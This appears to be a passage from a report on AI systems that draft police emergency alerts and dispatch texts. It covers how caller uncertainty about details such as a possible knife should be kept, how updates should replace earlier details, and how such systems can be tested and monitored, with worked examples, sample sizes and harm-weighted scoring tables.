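> Riverton Police: A man attacked a shop worker on Mill Street. He was LAST SEEN about 9:00 PM going toward Riverton Station. Police do not know where he is now. A witness saw something in his hand that might be a knife. If you are between the river and Oak Avenue, GO INSIDE and LOCK DOORS. Call 911 if you are in danger.

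This takes 320 of the 360 characters, which leaves 40 for a short link.

| Caller's words | Officers read | The public reads | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark hoodie, maybe navy" | "Dark hoodie" | Nothing | Officers can't tell navy from black at night, and a dark hoodie would make suspects of too many strangers | Inferred |
| "Something in his hand" | "object in man's hand" | "something in his hand" | This is what the caller saw | Inferred |
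| "Might be a knife" | His exact words | The same words | It affects how officers approach and gives residents a reason to go inside | Untested |
| "Went toward the station" | "going toward station", then "location now unknown" | The same, in full sentences | Heading somewhere is different from being there | Untested |
| "Five minutes ago" | "about 9:00 PM" | "about 9:00 PM" | A clock time stays correct, and "about" shows that he was estimating | Inferred |

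The responder version includes "one caller" so that officers who later hear about the knife on the radio will know it may be the same report repeated. This is an inference from the research Teigen reviews, in which repeated hedges sounded like confirmation.

The WEA names the town because Austin residents doubted an alert that didn't name the city. The instruction is firm because going indoors makes sense whether or not he has a knife. The river and Oak Avenue are each about a mile from the shop, the farthest he could have run in ten minutes. The WEA capitalizes only the sighting and the actions, following Sutton's advice to use capitals selectively. "Go inside" replaces "take cover", an idiom that the *At-a-Glance Guide for Creating Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEAs)* (2015) warns is hard for deaf users of American Sign Language to understand. Of these choices, experiments directly support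 only the overall structure of source, hazard, place, time and guidance.

This alert asks residents to go indoors, not to search for the man, so it can leave out a description, though a chief might reasonably object that residents can't look out for him without one. A description would become worth adding if police obtained a clear picture from a camera.

Older phones and networks need a version of no more than 90 characters:

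> Riverton Police: Attack on Mill St 9 PM. Attacker not found. GO INSIDE and LOCK DOORS.

This takes 86 characters and leaves out the knife, because there was no room for "might be". When space runs out, a drafting system should cut the whole doubtful detail, never only the words that mark it as doubtful. In its June draft, the FCC proposed retiring these short versions, and later that month it voted to seek comment on changes to the system (FCC, 2026). Even without them, the same incident can need several texts. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, describe emergency managers handling short and long WEAs, broadcast alerts, mass-messaging platforms and social media at once. A model can produce all of these in seconds, but each extra version increases the risk that "might be" is dropped.

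The Federal Register (2025) lists eighteen alerts for which phone companies must support multilingual templates, including tornadoes, fires and 911 outages. None of the templates covers a police suspect, so an agency would have to translate the Riverton message without one. Its short sentences should be easier to translate than a string of hedges, but that is untested.

### How an update should replace a detail

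At 9:20 PM an officer watches the shop's security video and sees that the object was a phone. An update saying "Suspect is unarmed" would claim too much, because the video shows what was in his hand but not in his pockets.

An update for officers could read:

> UPDATE 9:20 PM, Mill St assault. Shop video shows the object in the suspect's hand was a phone. This replaces our earlier wording, "might be a knife". We don't know if he has a weapon, and we have not located him.

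The update gives the old detail, the new one and the evidence for the change. If it gave only the new detail, an officer who had read the first message might think the man was carrying a phone as well as a knife. Software that merged the two messages could produce the same error. This wording is untested.

The public needs the correction too. FEMA's *Updating and Canceling Alerts* (2020) explains that cancelling a WEA stops the repeats and removes the alert from official feeds but doesn't notify the public, so the sender has to issue a new alert with the same event code as the original. FEMA also wants agencies to correct false alerts through the same systems that carried them, which UC Davis didn't do after its drill.

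The OASIS format has an "Update" message type that refers to the earlier alert by its sender, identifier and time, so software can tell which message it replaces. Readers need the same information in words. Many will have both texts on their phones, while others will have only one, because they switched alerts off or moved out of range. The update therefore has to make sense to someone who never saw the first alert:

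> Riverton Police UPDATE 9:20 PM: Video shows the man who attacked a shop worker on Mill Street was holding a phone. This replaces our 9:10 PM report that it might be a knife. Police do not know if he has a weapon or where he is. The alert area now reaches Route 9, not Oak Avenue. GO INSIDE and LOCK DOORS. Call 911 if you are in danger.

At 336 characters, this still fits. It widens the area because the man has had ten more minutes to move, and it names the old boundary so that people just beyond Oak Avenue notice the change. The instructions are repeated word for word. People can take new wording as a sign that the situation has changed, so a drafting system should copy whatever is still true rather than paraphrase it. That is an inference from Teigen's review.

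Sometimes a detail needs updating only because it is old. If nobody has seen the man again by 9:40 PM, an update could read "No sighting since about 9:00 PM". Repeating "going toward Riverton Station" would make a 40-minute-old direction look new.

When police find the suspect, the last message should also name the original incident. Sutton's template repeats the hazard, place and time, then adds that the threat is over and what people can now do. In the Portland experiment, which tested this kind of message, complete messages reduced people's need to look for more information and made it easier for them to decide what to do. If police are sure they have the right man, they could send "The man who attacked a shop worker on Mill Street about 9:00 PM is in custody. You may go outside."

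## How can an alert-drafting system be tested?

Nobody has measured whether the careful version of the Riverton alert would lead officers to act better than the overconfident one. A single test couldn't show this, because a draft can repeat a caller's words accurately and still mislead the officer who reads it. Developers should run the cheapest tests first, so they can reject a failing system before running an expensive trial.

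| Test, in order | What it asks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source check | Does the draft keep the caller's certainty for each detail? | Whether the caller was right |
| Calibration check | Do the stated confidences match what proved true? | How readers understand the wording |
| Reader test | Do readers form the intended belief within seconds? | What they do next |
| Simulator trial | Do responders act better? | Habits that form over months of real alerts |

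### What each test involves

For the source check, a tester lists every detail in a call, labels how sure the caller was and looks for each detail in the draft. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) describes a similar check on AI descriptions of police body-camera video. A language model judged whether the footage supported each reported event. Across 27 public recordings, it found no support for 13.6% to 29.5% of the events reported by each of four AI systems.

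Two people also labelled 100 of the events without seeing the judge's answers, and the judge's answers matched their final labels on 96. The judge wrongly accepted one of the 25 events they had rejected, but with so few examples the true error rate for such events could be almost one in five. The scheme counted "uncertain" events as unsupported, which is a cautious rule for evidence, but a test of alerts needs to keep "uncertain" as a separate category.

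A model acting as judge may overlook missing words, just as an approver who rereads only the draft may. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them, as reported in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem for people who review AI-drafted legal documents. Having the judge work down the list of labelled details should make a dropped "I think" easier to see, although people would still have to check the judge's answers.

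A draft passes the source check if it accurately reports what the caller said, even if the caller was mistaken. The calibration check compares the system's confidence with what officers eventually found, and it needs many incidents. If the system gives each of 100 details a confidence of 60%, anywhere from 50 to 70 of them could easily be right by chance alone. In Simpson and Orosco's data from Chandler, Arizona, a city of about 260,000 people, 4,120 calls began as weapon calls over seven years, or about 590 a year. A system that used five confidence levels equally often would need about ten months there to collect 100 weapon calls at each level, even if police learned the truth about every call.

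In the reader test, the tester first decides what readers should believe. For one alert, that might be that there is an even chance of a gun, the sighting was ten minutes ago and the location is unknown. Officers see the alert for five seconds, or hear it over a noisy radio, then estimate the chance of a gun and say where they would look. The tester records how far their answers are from the intended belief and how much the answers vary between officers.

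Testing a BOLO requires a second round of questions the next day, because officers use it for longer. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, a study of AI-written police reports by Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and continued the experiment 24 hours later.

An officer can understand an alert correctly and still make a bad decision. In the migraine experiment, people took two phrases to mean about the same probability but gave very different advice after reading them. Only a simulator trial can show whether officers who read an alert stop farther away, take cover or hold their fire. Even a simulator trial can't show how an officer will act after receiving 200 hedged weapon reports and finding three weapons.

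### Building the test set

The test set should contain audio as well as transcripts, since some errors begin in transcription. Real emergency calls contain genuine panic, but also victims' private details. Using actors avoids the privacy problem, and their script supplies the right answers. *TaigiSpeech* (2026) describes an existing collection, CARES, in which 40 actors aged 23 to 91 performed emergency dialogues. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) presents role-played customer calls in fourteen English accents. Both collections are meant for speech recognition, so a tester would still have to label how sure each speaker was.

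For radio traffic, *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (Srivastava, Chou and colleagues, 2024) provides about 62,000 transcribed transmissions from Chicago. They total 46 hours, averaging less than three seconds each, and both people and software found them hard to transcribe. Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested three off-the-shelf systems on Baltimore police radio in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*. The best had a word error rate of 0.48, or about one wrong, missing or added word for every two words spoken, and it often missed the numbers in police codes. A later version of the same system did worse, at 0.60, so an update isn't necessarily an improvement.

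Overall error rates can also hide the mistakes that matter most. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) reports tests on 480 recordings of emergency medical conversations. Some transcripts had few errors overall but many in the symptoms. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring 1,482 names, numbers and codes individually. However, it replaced files that had speech errors or severe quality problems with new recordings. A test for alerts should keep such files and add other difficult cases.

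| Recording | Invented example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | "He's got a gun. No, sorry, that's his phone" | Report no gun |
| Drill | Firefighters rehearse a warehouse fire | Send no alert |
| Overlapping incidents | A crash and a robbery alternate on one channel | Keep the robber's description out of the crash report |
| Garbled audio | Static covers the word before "at Town Hall" | Mark the word as unclear and ask for a replay |
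| Clear sighting | "I can see the rifle, he's holding it" | Report the rifle without a hedge |

The clear sighting tests whether a system hedges everything. For garbled audio, a tester can gradually add static to an acted call and note when the system starts guessing instead of asking for a replay.

Testers can give a system pairs of calls that differ in one detail to see whether that detail changes its response. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models pairs of call transcripts that differed only in a detail such as a suspect's race, and asked for a dispatch priority. Bias appeared mainly when it was unclear how serious the incident was. The 19,800 answers came from only 15 pairs of scenarios, repeated with little changed beyond the opening and closing phrases, so the test was much less varied than one might expect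 from the total.

An alert test could use the same method in two ways. Changing "he has a gun" to "I think he has a gun" should change the draft, while changing the man's race should not change the wording about the gun. Most of the pairs should be ambiguous, because Guey and colleagues found the problem in ambiguous cases.

Each category needs enough recordings to reveal uncommon failures. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent recordings, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence, or about 3% for 100 recordings. The tester should also keep some recordings private and replace them regularly, as *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* suggests for speech tests, so that developers can't train on the answers.

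### Where the right answers come from

For a real call, the tester usually has to rely on the closure record, which officers complete when they finish with an incident. Many of these records establish very little about what happened. Simpson and Orosco excluded 52,109 cancelled calls because they needed events that both a dispatcher and an officer had handled. Of the calls that opened as a "suspicious circumstance", 87% closed under the same label, which doesn't show whether anything suspicious had happened. If the man had gone by the time police arrived, the record can't confirm the description of his jacket or what he was carrying.

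The alert can also influence the record. An officer who reads "armed" may be more likely to close the incident as a weapon call, just as the officers in Gillooly's study tended to follow the dispatcher's priority. The NAIAC Law Enforcement Subcommittee's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), a draft checklist from a US advisory body, calls for testers to choose a stand-in for the truth that is independent of the tool. A closure code entered by someone who has read the alert doesn't meet that standard.

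Searches create another bias. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system marks 100 men as 80% likely to be armed and another 100 as 20% likely. Officers search 90 men from the higher-risk group and 30 from the lower-risk group, with no further clue about who is armed. They find weapons on 72 men in the first group and 6 in the second. If the database counts the men who weren't searched as unarmed, it will show that 72% of the first group and 6% of the second were armed, and the system will appear to overestimate the risk in both groups.

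The tester should therefore record each detail as confirmed, disproved or never settled. Unsettled details should be left out of the calibration score, but the tester should report how many there were at each confidence level. Calculating the score only from men police searched is still risky, because officers may search those who look most suspicious. Security or body-camera video can provide a better answer for some incidents, and reviewers should watch it without seeing the alert.

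### What existing resources measure

The largest collection of AI-written warnings is *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026), which contains more than 400,000 messages that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated about nearly 18,000 crises. Twelve of the 13 crisis types are natural hazards, and the other covers attacks. Each event has one message that follows expert guidelines and three deliberately flawed ones, with a bad tone, bad instructions or both.

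CrisiText is useful for testing style and safety advice. It also presents each crisis as a series of about six events, so a tester can see whether a model stays consistent from one update to the next. But it can't test whether a model preserves the uncertainty in its source material. For the attack scenarios, Gonella and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to leave out "suppositions", and the model sometimes added steps that the original description didn't contain. They accepted these additions because their task "does not require strictly factual reporting". They acknowledge that they did little analysis of factual accuracy or of the harm a misleading warning could cause.

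Their main automatic scores compare a model's message with the guideline version. One of them, ROUGE-1, counts shared words:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ total words in both messages

Suppose the guideline version is "Police say a man may have a gun". The draft "Police say a man has a gun" scores 0.80 on word overlap, although it removes the doubt, while "A man might be armed, according to police" keeps the doubt and scores only 0.38. CrisiText also used a score based on similarity of meaning and a model judge that rated tone and instructions, but neither would directly measure a change in certainty. Training a model to score well on CrisiText could make it worse at handling an uncertain weapon report.

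The proposals for testing AI police reports focus more on facts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* calls for the US National Institute of Justice to fund a way to measure whether reports are accurate and complete. The Justice Department would then test every new product and major update and publish the results. The proposal also suggests introducing the tools in phases and comparing reports with video every month, which police in Boulder have tried.

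In related experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, experienced officers corrected reports that contained false statements, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and knew that this was a university exercise, so they might do better at work. The same method could test whether the people who approve alerts notice when uncertainty has been removed. The tester would take an accurate draft that says a suspect "might be" holding a knife and change "might be" to "is".

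Approval rates are a poor substitute for such a test. Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports without telling them which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, they rated the reports on clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and utility. A supervisor could give a report good marks for all five without considering whether it preserved a witness's doubt.

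The NAIAC subcommittee includes calibration error among the possible measures in its checklist. But for tools that write reports from body-camera footage, it suggests staff hours as the unit of analysis. By that measure, a system that quickly wrote "armed" would do better than one that stopped to ask whether the caller had seen a gun.

### Scoring errors by harm

An error count treats a wrong age and a falsely reported knife as equally bad. A harm-weighted score gives each error a penalty and adds up the penalties, so a lower total is better. In the invented example below, a caller reports an assault and is sure about six details but not about the other four. The penalties are for a dispatch text to officers.

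| Detail | Was the caller sure? | Penalty if stated as fact | Penalty if hedged | Penalty if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Yes | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Victim is bleeding | Yes | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Time of sighting | Yes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Red jacket | Yes | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attacker is male | Yes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Left on foot | Yes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Had a knife | No | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Attacker's name | No | 10 | 0 | 1 |
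| Went toward the park | No | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| About 20 years old | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A draft that states everything as fact scores 24, and one that hedges everything scores 16. A draft that leaves out all four doubtful details scores 12, mostly because officers wouldn't hear about the knife. A draft that states the six certain details, hedges the knife and the direction, and leaves out the name and age scores only 2.

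A test that penalised only overconfidence would give a perfect score to the draft that hedges everything. Counting every mismatch equally would rank that draft last of the four, with six errors compared with four for the draft that states everything as fact. The weights reverse that order because wrongly reporting a knife or giving a wrong name can do more harm than several unnecessary hedges.

The weights are value judgements, so dispatchers, officers and residents should help set them before anyone sees the results. The tester should then check whether reasonable changes to the weights alter the ranking. If the penalty for a hedged address rose from 6 to 15, for example, hedging everything would score 25 and become the worst choice. Public alerts need their own table, with a much higher penalty for a wrong name.

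Mustafa and Husain did not combine their measures into one number, because accurate transcription could then hide unsupported events. A single number for alerts could likewise hide false weapon reports if the system described hundreds of jackets correctly. An agency should publish the errors for each type of detail alongside the total and set a separate limit for false weapon reports and false names.

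### The missing trial

Taylor's simulator experiment didn't compare ways of expressing doubt about a gun. A new trial could start with one recorded call, in which a woman says she saw something dark in a man's hand that might have been a gun. Officers would hear one of three versions, chosen at random:

- "Subject is holding a gun."
- "Subject appears to be holding a gun."
- "Caller saw a dark object in his hand, not sure if it was a gun."

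The man would have a phone in half the scenes and a real-looking gun in the other half. Without the gun scenes, a wording that made officers dangerously slow would look like a success. The simulation should begin while the officers are still driving, so they can choose where to stop and whether to wait for a second car.

The number of officers depends on how small a difference the trial needs to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of mistaken shooting with two wordings, then approximately:

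officers per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

| Rates of mistaken shooting | Officers per group |
|---|---|
| 62% and 28% | About 30 |
| 62% and 42% | About 95 |
| 62% and 52% | About 380 |

The top row shows the difference Taylor found between mentioning a gun and not mentioning one. A change of wording will probably have a smaller effect, so the last row is a safer basis for planning. Three groups of 380 come to 1,140 officers for the phone scenes alone, compared with 306 in Taylor's whole experiment. Comparing every pair of wordings while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% would raise the number per group to about 510.

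Having each officer respond to several different calls would reduce the number needed. If each officer faces m phone scenes, the requirement becomes:

officers needed = original number × [1 + (m − 1)r] ÷ m

Here r measures how alike one officer's decisions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With four phone scenes and an r of 0.3, the study needs about 180 officers per group instead of 380. Each officer should hear the same style of wording throughout, with the gun and phone scenes in random order. Because officers learn from earlier scenes, the researchers should also report results from the first scene separately.

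The gun scenes need another measure, because every officer who faced a gun in Taylor's experiment fired. Researchers could record how long officers took to respond and whether they were behind cover. They should decide in advance how much delay would be unacceptable. Suppose the limit is 0.1 seconds and response times have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. If officers respond equally fast to both wordings, a trial needs about 250 officers per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a longer delay. A smaller trial might find no significant delay simply because it had too few officers.

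If the fuller statement of doubt reduced mistaken shootings without slowing responses to real guns, agencies would have good reason to adopt it. If it also slowed those responses, they would have to weigh one harm against the other. If all three wordings gave similar results, developers should put more effort into checking weapon reports and less into phrasing them.

### Monitoring after release

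A system can first draft alerts that nobody receives, so that staff can compare them with what dispatchers wrote. It could then go live in one district at a time. The NAIAC subcommittee ranks this staggered rollout above a simple before-and-after comparison, and randomised trials above both. Dispatch texts could suit a blind trial if officers can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the message.

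The agency should keep the original audio, the transcript, the model's draft and the text that went out, along with the model version and the approver's changes. Some police software makes this impossible. In 2025 the EFF, a digital rights group, reported that drafts from Axon's report-writing tool, Draft One, disappear when the officer closes the window. California now requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report and a record of later changes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An agency could voluntarily apply the same rule to alerts. Optional safeguards may not be enough. Techdirt's *ACLU Points Out More Problems With AI-Generated Police Reports* mentions a video in which Axon's chief executive acknowledged that most agencies had left one of Draft One's review features switched off.

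Comparing drafts with sent texts shows which errors approvers caught, but not which they missed. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a similar comparison for AI-written replies to patients. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those staff used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so staff were rejecting many bad drafts. But failure to pass on an urgent problem was 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used. That difference could easily be chance, since staff used only 132 drafts and it amounts to one or two messages.

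Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of the alerts sent, including those that led to no complaint or arrest. If 2% of alerts contain a serious error, measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes a sample of about 750. *LogiDebrief* (2025) gives an idea of the work involved. One American emergency centre manually reviews 3.32% of its calls, or 2,000 to 2,300 a month. Each review takes an average of 11.5 minutes, for a total of roughly 380 to 440 hours a month.

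Software can check every alert, and a smaller human sample can correct its count. Molloy and colleagues used this method to count words in police radio traffic:

corrected rate = software's rate on the unchecked alerts − (software's rate on the checked sample − human rate on the checked sample)

Suppose software finds a lost hedge in 6% of the alerts that nobody has checked. In a random sample of 500 alerts checked by both software and people, the software finds one in 5% and people find one in 8%. The software's rate in the sample is 3 percentage points too low, so the corrected rate is 6 + 3, or 9%. In the Baltimore data, this correction gave reliable margins of error for 56% of police keywords, compared with 43% for software alone and 27% for the human sample alone. Because it still failed for nearly half the words, an agency shouldn't rely on it for rare errors such as a false name. The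 agency would do better to have people review every alert that names a suspect or mentions a weapon, and a sample of the rest.

Each month the agency should publish how many alerts it sent, how many it corrected, how long the corrections took and whether they reached the people who had received the original. It should include errors its reviewers found as well as those residents reported. A rise in corrections may only mean that reviewers are catching more errors, so the agency should also publish how many alerts they checked. When a vendor changes the model, the agency should rerun the test set before the new version drafts a live alert, and report the new version's errors separately from the old one's.
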